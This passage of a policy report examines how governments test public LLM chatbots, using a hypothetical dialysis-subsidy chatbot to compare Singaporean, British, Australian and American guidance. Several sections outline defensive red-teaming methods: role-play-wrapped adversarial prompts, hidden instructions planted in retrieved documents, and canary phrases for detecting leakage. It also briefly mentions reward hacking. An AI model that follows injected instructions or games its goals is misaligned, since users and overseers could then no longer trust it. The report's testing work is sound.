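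The financing chatbot needs thorough tests for inaccuracy, undesirable content and adversarial prompts, because anyone can type anything into it, many of its users are ill or elderly, and nobody checks its answers before users see them. Leakage matters less while the chatbot uses only published rules. Bias matters more if the chatbot recommends schemes to people instead of just listing them.

IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot for internal use that summarises medical histories and advises on triage. It treats inaccuracy and bias as concerns but suggests that leakage could matter less because the chatbot is internal. That seems too relaxed for a system that reads medical records, since IMDA warns elsewhere in the kit that retrieval can fetch documents the user has no right to see, and this can happen inside an organisation too. The kit does, however, recommend a small set of basic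 tests even for risks that a team considers minor.

### Setting the pass mark

A threshold is the score an application must reach in a test before release. IMDA lets each organisation choose its own, because a mistake that hardly matters in a poetry application could hurt someone in a medical one.

IMDA sets zero-tolerance thresholds, which it calls "hard-gates", for illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, and for high-stakes topics such as self-harm. If a single prompt in the benchmark produces such content, the team fixes the application and tests again until none does. The financing chatbot's team would want to add a hard-gate for advice to skip or delay treatment. IMDA acknowledges that an application that passes may still produce this content in response to prompts outside the benchmark.

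Where no absolute standard exists, the kit recommends that the chatbot do at least as well as the staff who now answer these questions, similar applications, its underlying model, or its previous version. A team with nothing to compare against can run a quick sample test and use the results to set the threshold.

The agency can compare the chatbot with its helpline staff only if it has measured how often the staff give wrong answers. Matching the underlying model is too weak a standard, because that model may answer medical questions freely. Comparing the chatbot with a previous version can reveal new faults but not those the two versions share, and a first release has no previous version.

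Comparisons between models also need enough test prompts. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* scores models on 50 prompts from RabakBench, the Singaporean test set, in four settings. A refusal rate of 88% or more puts a model in the top third, and a rate of 84% or less puts it in the bottom third. With 50 prompts, those cutoffs are only two answers apart. A difference that small can easily be due to chance, so it is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

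IMDA wants developers to set the threshold before testing, so that nobody adjusts it to fit the score. After testing, the team should tighten the threshold if the failures are worse than expected, and may relax it if, for example, another safeguard catches the errors later. Any change needs evidence and a written record. The people who decide on a change often want to launch the application, so the record is an important protection, and it works best if someone outside the team reads it.

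### Litmus and its 95% default

Litmus, GovTech's testing service for government applications, uses 1,600 prompts meant to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate answers on topics including security, specialised advice, undesirable content and political content. By default, an application passes if 95% of its answers are safe, but agencies can adjust this threshold. According to GovTech's product page, *Litmus*, developers can run the tests through a web app or automatically when the code changes. The page, last updated in May 2025, labels the service a proof of concept, but IMDA presented it as a working service in January 2026.

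A 95% pass mark on 1,600 prompts allows up to 80 unsafe answers. IMDA defends this as a realistic balance on the grounds that most users are harmless, a few are skilled and motivated, and no application can resist every creative attack. That explains why the mark is below 100%, but not why GovTech chose 95% over 93% or 98%.

A single score can also hide many failures in one category. If Litmus had four categories of 400 prompts each, an application could fail 80 of the 400 on specialised advice, or one in five, and still pass. To prevent this, IMDA requires developers to investigate and fix even one high-stakes failure, such as harmful specialised advice or an answer that could mislead citizens, whatever the overall score. For the financing chatbot, the 95% threshold therefore applies only to milder failures, such as an ill-judged remark about a political party. Someone has to read each unsafe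 answer to tell whether it is high-stakes.

None of IMDA's four categories covers ordinary factual accuracy. A chatbot could do well on all four and still quote last year's income ceiling, so the agency needs a separate accuracy test.

### Testing the whole application

The main kind of test is what IMDA calls output testing. Testers put questions to the application as a user would, with every filter and document in place, and judge only its answers. They can use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts, to check for failures the team can foresee. For long conversations and unexpected failures, they can use red teaming, in which people or other AI systems adapt their prompts as they look for weaknesses. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard on both methods, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*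 (2026).

To test accuracy, the team writes questions with expected answers and compares the chatbot's answers with them. A program can check yes-or-no answers exactly. Longer answers are harder to check because a correct one may be worded differently from the expected answer. IMDA suggests splitting longer answers into separate claims and checking each one.

Suppose a user asks how to claim a dialysis subsidy, and the expected answer contains five claims. The chatbot makes four claims, three of which match. IMDA's measure of precision, here the share of the answer's claims that are correct, is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. The kit defines completeness as accurate claims in the answer divided by claims in the expected answer, which gives 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. This definition works only if "accurate" means that a claim matches an expected one, because otherwise a chatbot could score above 100% by adding true but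 useless facts.

IMDA suggests that a question-answering application may put precision first, since users can ask again if something is missing. This is risky for the financing chatbot, because someone who has never heard of a scheme will not know to ask about it.

If the team has no expected answers, it can test grounding, which is whether the source documents support each claim. The AI Verify Foundation, in its report on a pilot that paired companies with specialist testers, warns that some versions of this metric require the source to support a claim, while others require only that the source not contradict it. If the chatbot invents a helpline number that the documents never mention, the answer fails the first version and passes the second.

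The team must also ask questions that the chatbot should decline. IMDA recommends focusing on questions that sound related to the chatbot's subject but fall outside it, such as whether dialysis can wait until the subsidy arrives. GovTech's open-source tool KnowOrNot runs a similar test. It generates questions and answers from an application's documents, removes the information needed for one answer at a time, and checks whether the model still tries to answer.

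An application that refused everything would pass many safety tests, so the kit also calls for tests with legitimate requests. One public benchmark, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 that are dangerous. One of the safe prompts is a question about how to make one's wife "explode with laughter". The financing chatbot should refuse that question anyway because it is off-topic, so the team needs its own harmless questions that look dangerous, such as whether a scheme covers treatment after an overdose.

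Testers can check for leakage by planting a canary phrase, a made-up string that appears nowhere else, in a document the chatbot should keep private. If the phrase turns up in an answer, the chatbot has leaked text from the document. They write adversarial prompts by combining an attack technique with a goal, for example by wrapping a request for medical advice in a role-play. To test indirect attacks, they hide instructions in a document, ask an ordinary question that makes the chatbot retrieve it, and see whether the chatbot follows the instructions.

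### Why bias tests can disagree

One of the kit's two tests for bias is perturbation testing, in which the team changes a detail that should not matter, such as the user's gender, and checks whether the recommendation changes. The team does not need a set of correct answers to run this test. It should also try indirect clues to such details, such as a mention of completed national service, which in Singapore suggests that someone is a male citizen.

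Parity testing does need them, because it compares the application's errors across groups. IMDA lists ten ways to do this and warns that no application can satisfy every measure of fairness at once. A small example shows why. Suppose the chatbot tells people whether they qualify for a subsidy, and that 50 of 100 people in group A qualify but only 20 of 100 in group B. The chatbot correctly says yes to 90% of those who qualify and wrongly says yes to 10% of those who don't, in both groups:

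| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify and hear yes | 45 | 18 |
| Do not qualify but hear yes | 5 | 8 |
| Share of yes answers that are right | 90% | 69% |

The chatbot treats the groups identically when measured by error rates, which are the same for both. By another measure it is unfair to group B, whose members are more likely to apply because of a wrong answer. The team has to decide which measure matters more. If an official checks each application anyway, the kit's reasoning favours giving eligible people in both groups the same chance of a yes. If nobody checks, it favours making a yes equally reliable in both groups.

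### Testing one part at a time

Output tests can show that the chatbot gave a wrong income ceiling, but not why. To look for the cause, the team can use component testing. It can test a part in isolation, or run the whole application with and without it and compare the results, which engineers call ablation.

IMDA compares retrieval to an open-book exam. A student who gets a question wrong may have opened the wrong chapter, or may have found the right one and misread it. For the chatbot, the team first checks whether the retrieval component found the current scheme rules. If it didn't, the team can change how it divides or searches the documents. If it did, the model used the rules incorrectly, and a stricter system prompt may help. Neither check will reveal that a document is out of date.

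The same approach works for filters. When a filter lets a harmful message through, the team looks up the score the filter gave it. If the filter blocks at 0.67, a score of 0.60 suggests the cut-off is too high for this kind of content. A score of 0.02 means the filter failed to detect the harm, so the team needs another filter.

Component tests are also useful when the output looks fine. An application can retrieve the wrong documents and still answer correctly, perhaps because the answer was in the model's training data. It may fail as soon as the rules change.

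Ablation can be misleading when safeguards overlap. If two filters catch the same messages, removing either one changes almost nothing, and a team might conclude that it needs neither. The team should also test with both removed. IMDA recommends rerunning the tests after any change to a component, because a new line in the system prompt can fix one failure and cause another.

### Checking the grader

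Teams use automated graders because a person can hardly judge 1,600 answers after every change to the code. Fixed rules work for simple checks, such as whether an answer contains an identity number. For checks that need interpretation, many teams give another LLM written criteria and use it as a judge. IMDA warns that such a judge may be inconsistent between runs, may favour longer answers, and may share the weaknesses it is supposed to detect. Human experts should check a sample of its judgments, particularly where the stakes are high.

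A grader's mistakes can decide whether an application passes. Suppose the chatbot gives 112 unsafe answers to the 1,600 Litmus prompts, so 93% of its answers are safe and it should fail. If the grader recognises only 70% of the unsafe answers and makes no other mistakes, it counts 78, and the chatbot passes with a score of 95.1%.

IMDA suggests that human reviewers start with answers in grey areas and review everything if they find serious problems. That might not be enough in this example, because 34 of the 1,522 answers that the judge marked safe are unsafe, and some of those may not look doubtful. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the answers marked safe. A sample of 50 would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all 34, while a sample of 200 would almost certainly include at least one.

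The grader should also differ from the application's own filters. IMDA launched Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for running these tests, and the AI Verify Foundation develops it further. One of Moonshot's safety benchmarks uses a version of LlamaGuard as the grader, because that version missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives IMDA considered. But LlamaGuard is also a common output filter. If the chatbot uses it to block harmful answers, the grader will probably miss any harmful answer that the filter misses. Moonshot lets users choose a different grader.

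### What a clean result can show

IMDA says there is no "magic number" of test prompts, but recommends at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one.

If the chatbot fails on a share *p* of questions, the chance that it passes all *n* independent test questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At 95% confidence, this is the highest failure rate consistent with passing every question, because a chatbot with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so.

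| Prompts, with no failures | Failure rate could still be | Failures per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 19 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But 50 answers without a failure are weak evidence that a public chatbot is safe, and one failure among the 50 raises the limit to 9.1%. The same arithmetic applies to hard-gates. If none of 100 prompts about skipping dialysis produces dangerous advice, the chatbot could still give such advice in response to up to 3% of similar questions.

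All of this holds only if the test questions resemble what people will ask. Suppose one real question in ten mixes Malay and English, the chatbot gets 30% of those wrong, and every test question is in standard English. The chatbot fails on at least 3% of real questions, but a test of 10,000 questions could find no failures. This is a realistic worry in Singapore. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) reports that models trained mainly on English and Western data can respond inconsistently to the same prompt in another language. One company in the assurance pilot had guardrails that worked in English but failed in Chinese.

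The questions must also be independent of each other. IMDA suggests using an LLM to expand a small set of examples, which saves work, but testers may learn little more from 200 variations on 20 questions than from the original 20. Similarly, repeating each question five times shows whether the chatbot answers consistently, which IMDA rightly wants to know, but it doesn't cover any new situations. A narrow confidence interval across repeated runs can therefore make testers too confident in the results.

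When a prompt fails a hard-gate, the team fixes the application and runs the test again until everything passes. By then the team has adjusted the application to those prompts, so passing is much weaker evidence that it will handle new ones. A careful team would set some prompts aside for the final test only.

None of these figures predicts how the chatbot will stand up to an attacker who keeps trying. Red teaming is more informative there.

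### An error about rare failures

In a footnote to the Starter Kit, IMDA writes that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk, but the correct number is about nine times that.

The number of prompts needed to see at least one failure is:

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate)

With these figures, the number of prompts needed is ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.9999), or about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A team that ran 10,000 prompts and relied on the footnote would believe it had almost certainly ruled out a failure rate of 0.01%, but if that were the true rate, it would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. Even 95% confidence requires about 30,000 prompts.

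The footnote cites the AI Verify Foundation's report on the assurance pilot, where the figure appears in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI. Mohiuddin gives no formula or source for it. A failure rate of 0.01% means an average of one failure in 10,000 prompts, so he may have mistaken the number of prompts at which one failure is expected for the number at which one is nearly certain. The mistake then passed into official guidance, where it looks like an established result.

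The correct figure strengthens Mohiuddin and IMDA's point that running huge numbers of prompts blindly is impractical. Mohiuddin's alternative is simulation, in which software generates thousands of varied scenarios aimed at unusual cases. This can find more failures, but because the sample is chosen to contain unusual cases, it doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

Larger tests also need a more accurate grader. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.01% would give about nine bad answers in 92,000. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of the good answers would add about 920 false alarms, and a person would have to read every flagged answer to find the nine bad ones.

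### From results to a decision

Even when an application scores above the threshold, IMDA wants the team to break down the results, for instance by subject, language or type of attack, and read the failures before launching. An application can be 99% accurate while the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous. Sometimes the test is at fault. For example, a good chatbot can get a very poor score if the judge misapplies its criteria.

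The kit recommends that developers continue testing after launch by rerunning a small selection of the original tests at regular intervals, adding new prompts when users report problems that the tests missed, and repeating the original benchmarks after a significant change, such as a new model or system prompt. For the financing chatbot, developers also need to update the expected answers when the documents change. If the income ceiling rises and the test still uses the old figure, it will mark a correct answer as wrong.

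Results from different applications are hard to compare because each team currently chooses its own prompts, grader and threshold. A score of 95% may mean quite different things at two agencies. IMDA hopes that shared tests will eventually allow public rankings of applications, but in July 2026 Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) still listed comparability as an unsolved problem in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* The institute keeps most of the Starter Kit's method and extends it to agents, which the kit leaves for a later edition. It recommends checking the steps an agent takes as well as the result, and whether the agent did what it claims to have done.

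### Which local benchmarks exist

The kit names a set of "core benchmarks" that teams can use without writing their own tests. In January 2026 IMDA had five in development for Singapore and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and had released none of them:

| Benchmark | When IMDA promised it on Moonshot | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore general facts | By 2026 | In development in January 2026 |
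| Singapore law | By 2026 | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Singapore undesirable content | By 2026 | In development in January 2026 |
| ASEAN general facts | Progressively from 2026 | In development in January 2026 |
| ASEAN undesirable content | Progressively from 2026 | In development in January 2026 |

IMDA is building the legal benchmark with Scale AI (2026), an American company that announced the work in July. The benchmark will test whether a model knows the law and whether it notices that important facts are missing and asks for them. A financing chatbot needs the same skill when someone asks about a subsidy without mentioning their income. Scale AI commits only to releasing a subset of its joint benchmarks, "where possible", so developers may never get the whole test. Withholding some questions would, however, prevent labs from training their models on them. It is unclear whether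 the other four benchmarks have come out since January.

In the meantime, IMDA suggests RabakBench and SGHateCheck. SGHateCheck is a set of more than 20,000 prompts on hate speech in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish. An agency that already uses the LionGuard filter should be cautious about RabakBench, because the test shares the filter's definitions of harm and may miss the same harmful content.

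Moonshot already covers some harms that are not specific to the region. It includes nine of the twelve categories in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, whose public version has 100 prompts per category. One of the nine, specialised advice, is the closest to the financing chatbot's main danger, though IMDA says the benchmark is not localised to Singapore or ASEAN.

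Even if all five local benchmarks are published, none is likely to include a question about the current income ceiling for a dialysis subsidy. The team will have to write such questions with the officials who run the schemes.

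## Test requirements in British, Australian and American guidance

British and Australian guidance offers less help with writing test questions than IMDA's does, but it lists more things to test, including whether staff can switch a system off and what happens when one of its parts breaks. American guidance consists mostly of voluntary suggestions, along with some recent technical work on the statistics of benchmarks. None of the three countries' documents sets a pass mark like the 95% default in GovTech's Litmus.

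### The British framework

Britain's AI Testing Framework began at a workshop in March 2025. The Cross-Government Testing Community, which brings together testers from different departments, published a beta version that June, according to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post on the blog of the Central Digital and Data Office. The community's chair wrote the text. In it, Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, sets out 11 principles:

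1. Test in conditions that reflect real use.
2. Test the quality and diversity of the data.
3. Test how the system behaves when it runs unattended.
4. Retest whenever the model, the data or the software around them changes.
5. Match the depth of testing to the risk.
6. Check that people can explain or at least interpret the outputs.
7. Treat ethical failures, such as unfairly denying someone a service, as risks to test for.
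8. Look for behaviour that nobody intended.
9. Check that the system fails safely.
10. Measure speed, scale and resilience as well as accuracy.
11. Start testing at the beginning of the project and keep observing.

The fifth principle determines how much work the others require. A tool that corrects typing errors needs light checks, while a system that could endanger lives needs exhaustive ones, possibly including an external audit. The team classifies its own system by its effect on safety and legal rights, its scale and how new the technology is. Boban does not define where "high-risk" begins, so two departments could classify the same financing chatbot differently.

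The framework also has 21 quality attributes, which turn broad aims into things a tester can check. For safety, the team tries worst-case scenarios. For accessibility, it audits the chat window against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2, level AA. For autonomy, it pushes the chatbot beyond its intended limits and checks that it hands the user over to a person. Some attributes, such as "reward hacking" (gaming a goal instead of achieving it), matter more for other kinds of system. Boban's example is a cleaning robot that sits by its charging dock to exploit its scoring.

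### From planning to monitoring

Boban links these attributes to seven phases of delivery, each of which should produce evidence. During planning, the team lists the main risks and writes down target values, such as a maximum error rate. IMDA likewise tells teams to set the threshold before they test.

The phases for preparing data and training a model apply less well to the chatbot, because the agency rents its model. The agency can still check that its documents cover every scheme, and it can compare candidate models on the same questions.

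The main tests come in the validation phase and produce a scorecard. In Boban's example, a system meets its 90% accuracy target and responds in 800 milliseconds on average, within the one-second limit, but testers find two security vulnerabilities. The test report recommends release, release with conditions, or more work. Boban wants the team to resolve every critical defect or find an acceptable workaround. The team must also fix ethical and safety problems, unless they are "not fixable", in which case the governance board can explicitly accept them. IMDA's hard-gates are stricter because they allow no such exception.

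Before launch, an operational test checks that staff can override the system, stop it and fall back on manual work. Boban suggests measuring how long a full shutdown takes and what share of AI decisions staff override. The override rate would be of little use to the chatbot's team, because the public sees the answers before any official does. Shutdown time is more useful because it measures how long the agency would need to take the chatbot offline if it started telling people to postpone dialysis.

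At launch, the team quickly checks the main functions in the live service and records who approved the release. Afterwards it watches for drift, a change over time in what users ask or how the system responds. Boban's examples of retesting include quarterly regression tests, which check that earlier functions still work, and an annual audit.

### Modules for a public chatbot

The tests themselves come in nine modules, from which each team chooses according to the type of system and its risk. For the financing chatbot they could look like this:

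| Module | What the team would test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data and input validation | Whether the scheme documents are complete and current, and whether the application handles unsuitable input | Record of document checks; working input checks |
| Functionality | Whether answers are correct, relevant and suitable in tone | Accuracy scores and human ratings |
| Bias and fairness | Whether some groups get worse answers | Results by group; a signed reason for any gap that remains |
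| Explainability and transparency | Whether staff can trace an answer to its source | Logs that link answers to passages |
| Robustness and adversarial testing | Whether unusual or hostile messages defeat the safeguards | List of failures and fixes |
| Performance and efficiency | Whether the service copes with heavy demand | Response times under load |
| System and integration | Whether filters, documents, web page and helpline work together | Results of complete user journeys |
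| User acceptance and ethical review | Whether real users understand the answers | User results and formal sign-off |
| Continuous monitoring | Whether quality falls after launch | Dashboards, alerts and incident reports |

CDDO writes that "Not every project needs every test", but a public chatbot could hardly omit a whole module. Its team can instead save effort by varying how deeply it tests within each module. A short load test may be enough for a service with few users, while a service that gives medical advice needs more thorough testing in the functionality, adversarial and user modules.

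The framework is weaker on running the tests. For generative systems, Boban suggests combining numerical measures with human evaluation and trying adversarial prompts but, unlike IMDA, does not cover sample sizes or the reliability of automated graders. Boban does point teams to Inspect, an open-source tool from Britain's AI Security Institute for evaluating LLMs.

The testing framework's standing varies within government. Boban calls it "not a checklist or a rigid standard". Yet the Ministry of Justice says its own *AI governance framework* "must be used to guide all AI initiatives", and that document refers teams to the testing framework for their testing requirements. In May 2026 the Government Analysis Function's list of approved guidance for government, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards*, included the AI Playbook but not the more detailed testing framework.

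### What Australia requires before release

The Digital Transformation Agency separates duties from advice more clearly, although its required criteria bind only agencies that adopt the technical standard. They apply to formal testing, when the team fixes a version of the system and uses the results to decide on release. These are the parts on testing and monitoring:

| Statement | Required | Recommended |
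|---|---|---|
| 26: Test strategy | Reduce bias in the testing process; define how a test passes | Measure coverage; plan for enough tests |
| 27: Specified behaviour | Have people verify the tests; test correctness, human control, explainability, calibration and logging | – |
| 28: Safety and reliability | Test speed and resource use; negative testing, failure testing and fault injection; stress tests | Red teaming |
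| 29: Compliance | Check law, policy and coding standards; test for well-known vulnerabilities | – |
| 30: Consequences | Test with varied users in realistic scenarios | Robust regression testing |
| 37: Monitoring framework | – | Define reports and alerts; install tools; feed findings back into development |
| 38: Ongoing testing and monitoring | Test periodically; monitor performance, safety, security and other aspects | – |

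The explanatory notes to statement 26 address a problem rare in ordinary software: an LLM may answer the same question differently each time. If the chatbot gives a wrong income ceiling in 20% of its answers to one question, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the fault, and ten repetitions reduce that chance to 11% (0.8¹⁰). The notes suggest repeating tests and setting a threshold for the results. They also suggest comparing the system with the process it replaces, or changing an input and checking that the output changes as it should.

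BLEU, which the Digital Transformation Agency lists as an example metric for text generation, could mislead the chatbot's team. It measures how many of an answer's one- to four-word sequences also appear in a reference answer. If the chatbot reproduced a 20-word reference answer exactly, except for a wrong income ceiling in the middle, it would score about 86 out of 100, while a correct answer in different words could score far lower. Checking each claim, as IMDA suggests, would catch the error. The Digital Transformation Agency does warn that relying on a single metric can create false confidence.

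### Fault injection, red teaming and rollback

Statement 28 requires three kinds of test. In negative testing, the team gives the system input it should reject, such as a request for medical advice. In failure testing, the team checks what the system does when something goes wrong. In fault injection, the team causes a fault deliberately.

For example, the team could disconnect the chatbot's document store and ask for an income ceiling. A badly designed chatbot would give a figure from the model's training data instead of saying that it can't answer. The team could also slow down the output filter to see whether the application sends the answer unchecked. If it does, the filter offers no protection when heavy demand slows the system. These tests take little effort, and ordinary test questions would probably never reveal either fault.

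The Australian standard recommends red teaming but does not require it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, the web edition of these criteria, kept that wording in June 2026. An agency can therefore meet the standard without having anyone try persistently to break its public chatbot. The required tests partly overlap with red teaming because they include harmful inputs and well-known vulnerabilities, and a list of familiar prompt injections would arguably fall under both. But an attacker can rephrase a familiar attack, so the agency should treat red teaming as necessary for a chatbot open to anyone.

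The standard requires agencies to release a system in phases and check that it is ready, but it only recommends a mechanism for rollback, or returning to the last stable version after a failure. The notes suggest automatic rollback for critical failures defined in advance and a human decision for others.

Rollback may not always work for an application like the chatbot. The lab may have withdrawn the previous model, or the previous documents may contain last year's income ceiling. Being able to switch the service off and send users to a helpline is therefore at least as important as rollback, and the standard requires agencies to design and test human control.

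Statement 38 requires an agency to monitor safety after launch, including misuse and the disclosure of sensitive information, and to look for unintended consequences. The notes suggest checking whether some groups have stopped using the service, which complaints alone would not show. Statement 37 only recommends the alerts and tools that make such monitoring practical. An agency could therefore comply by having someone read the logs once a month, and the service could keep giving a dangerous answer for weeks. Statement 39 requires a process that gives each incident a severity level and leads to corrective and preventive action.

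### When the chatbot should not answer

Criterion 39 requires an agency to reduce harm through "prevention, detection, and intervention". The agency could prevent harm by leaving patient records out of the chatbot's document store, and detect it by filtering questions and answers, checking for sensitive information and logging faults. The notes list warnings, automatic recovery to a safe state, transfer of control and manual override as forms of intervention.

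These examples help a team design safeguards, but the Digital Transformation Agency says explanatory notes are not mandatory unless specified. An agency must have a way to detect harm, but it can meet the criterion without an output filter if it has another suitable mechanism. An assessor would therefore need to judge whether the whole design works, which is harder than checking that a filter exists.

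Criterion 80 requires the agency to identify and address situations in which the AI should give no output. The notes list eight:

- the system has low confidence
- the question is ambiguous or there are no reliable sources
- the question is complex
- the system's knowledge is limited
- an answer could breach privacy or safety
- the content is harmful
- the content is unlawful
- the content is misleading

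The chatbot's team could turn most of these into rules. If retrieval finds no relevant passage, for instance, the application could give the helpline number without calling the model. Low confidence is harder to use, because a model can state a wrong figure fluently and a numerical confidence score may be poorly calibrated. Complexity is a questionable reason to refuse. Someone who supports a disabled parent and has an irregular income will probably ask a complex question and is among those who most need help. The chatbot could instead ask for missing details or pass the question to an official.

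An agency could also overlook criterion 80 because it is in the part of the standard on training. That part is "conditional" when an agency builds on an existing model or buys a finished product, meaning that its statements still apply but may need an agreement with the provider, or rigorous testing and monitoring. A team that doesn't train a model might skip that part and miss the duty to decide when its chatbot should not respond.

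### What NIST suggests measuring

The American generative AI profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists 12 risks and suggests actions for managing them. The risks include confabulation, its term for hallucination, and others concerning privacy, harmful bias and security. Not every action applies to every organisation, so a company that trains models would choose different actions from an agency that rents one.

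The profile's section on measurement tells organisations to start with the most significant risks and to record which risks they cannot measure and why. The financing chatbot's team could count wrong answers in a test, but it might have no way to count the people who delayed treatment after reading one. Recording that gap would stop the people who approve the release from mistaking a missing measurement for a low risk.

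NIST makes several other suggestions that would affect the chatbot's tests. It advises against drawing conclusions about performance from narrow or anecdotal assessments, such as a successful demonstration. It recommends checking the sources that a system cites and giving the test results to whoever has authority to approve the release. It also suggests red teaming against prompt injection specifically, whereas the Australian criterion on red teaming lists only broader kinds of attack.

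NIST suggests reviewing guardrails regularly after release, particularly when people use the system in new circumstances. That review should include the original reasons for judging the system safe. For example, if the agency judged leakage unlikely because the chatbot read only published rules, that reason would no longer hold once the agency connected the chatbot to patient records.

The 2024 profile is still current, but its parent framework is due to change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March presentation, lists a revision that would remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion. The profile treats false information and harmful bias as risks, so the revision could affect it too.

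### Newer American work on evaluation

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released AI 800-2, a draft on how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the audience as technical staff at deployers, developers and outside evaluators. It states that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective but are useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

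A more technical report, AI 800-3, followed in February. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from generalised accuracy, which is how well a system would do on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. If a team asks 50 questions ten times each, and the chatbot always gets the same 40 right and the other 10 wrong, its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%, because another run would give the same score.

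Its accuracy on similar questions is much less certain. Only the 50 questions are independent, so the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or 5.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 91%. A team that wrongly treated all 500 answers as independent would get an interval of 76.5% to 83.5%. If the pass mark were 75%, this interval would lie entirely above it, and the team would be wrongly confident of a pass.

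NIST recommends a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions. In a simple version:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *μ* + *b*

Here *p* is the chance that the chatbot answers a given question correctly, *μ* is its general level of performance, and *b* is how easy that question is compared with the others. The model estimates how much *b* varies and uses this to calculate the uncertainty. NIST tried the approach in simulations and on 22 leading models with three popular benchmarks, and found that it could estimate generalised accuracy correctly and measure uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that do not use regression. The difficulty estimates can also help a team understand its benchmark. For example, if one question is far harder than the rest, its expected answer may be wrong.

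In August 2026 NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, and took comments on it until 6 October. The draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for designing a complete assessment of a particular system from an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method suits the chatbot better than a general benchmark does, because the organisation decides what to measure.

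NIST also runs AITE, a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. It began with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026), so it does not yet help developers of text chatbots.

International work leaves a similar gap. NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement and evaluation that includes several governments' AI institutes, published its *Best Practice Document* (2026) in July. The document excludes red teaming, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. A team could use it and NIST's statistical advice to run a sound benchmark, but would still have to decide for itself whether the score was good enough for release.

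### Who sets the pass mark

The British, Australian and American documents all leave that decision to the organisation that deploys the system:

| Question | UK AI Testing Framework | Australian technical standard | NIST generative AI profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pass mark? | The project team, during planning | The agency | The organisation |
| Is a number given? | Only in examples, such as 90% accuracy | No | No |
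| Must outsiders test? | No, though high-risk systems may need an external audit | No, but testers need some independence from developers | No, but NIST suggests independent evaluation in proportion to risk |
| What happens after a failure? | The team fixes the problem or finds a workaround, or governance accepts it | After launch, the agency must handle the incident and correct the cause; rollback is recommended | The organisation should have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk |
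| When is retesting due? | After changes, with quarterly and annual checks as examples | Periodically after deployment, with no set interval | Regularly, and when the organisation adapts a model to a new field |

One argument for letting agencies choose the required score is that, as IMDA points out, the same mistake does more harm in some applications than in others. A common required score would also mean little unless agencies used the same test questions. Suppose the chatbot answers 98% of simple questions correctly but only 70% of questions that involve several schemes. It scores 95.2% if nine-tenths of the test questions are simple, but 84% if half are. A team under pressure to reach 90% could therefore pass by choosing easier questions, without improving the chatbot's answers.

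The argument against letting agencies choose the threshold is that a team can pick one it already meets. If a pilot shows 86% accuracy, the team can write 85% into its test plan and report a pass. The British advice to set targets during planning makes this harder, but a team can still set a low target at the start or revise it later. NIST suggests including minimum thresholds in the organisation's approval policy, which would take the choice away from individual teams if the organisation did so. None of the three documents clearly requires the organisation to publish the threshold or have an outsider approve it.

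Even general guidance can include numerical targets. The *AI Testing Plan Template* (2025) from InfoGovANZ, a non-government body, suggests that users should complete at least 95% of tasks within the agreed time. That figure is no better justified than GovTech's, but a team that wanted to use 85% would have to change the template, and a reviewer could ask why.

Agencies have reason to set different thresholds for different applications, but a project team should not set its own in private. A central body could publish default thresholds for common types of application and let agencies depart from them with a written reason. Australia's suggestion to compare a system with the process it replaces would give the financing chatbot a sensible starting point. Someone outside the team should also choose some of the test questions, since the choice of questions alone can decide whether the chatbot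 scores 84% or 95%.

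## Who answers for the system, and what must be recorded

Suppose the financing chatbot passes its tests and goes live. Months later the ministry raises an income ceiling, and nobody replaces the old document. A woman asks the chatbot whether her father can get a dialysis subsidy. It quotes the old ceiling, she concludes that he earns too much, and he never applies. No official has refused him anything, so he has no decision letter, appeal deadline or case file.

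Governments have seven main devices for making someone answer for a mistake like this:

| Device | What goes in | What comes out | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named official | A person's name or post | Someone who approves the system and answers for its failures | The agency head, ministers, auditors |
| Impact assessment | Facts about the system's purpose, its data and the people it affects | A risk rating and the conditions for release | The official who approves the release |
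| Human review | The AI's output and the evidence behind it | An output that a person has confirmed, changed or rejected | The reviewer, if they have the time and authority |
| Audit log | Questions, answers, sources and version numbers | A trail for reconstructing what happened | Staff, auditors, courts |
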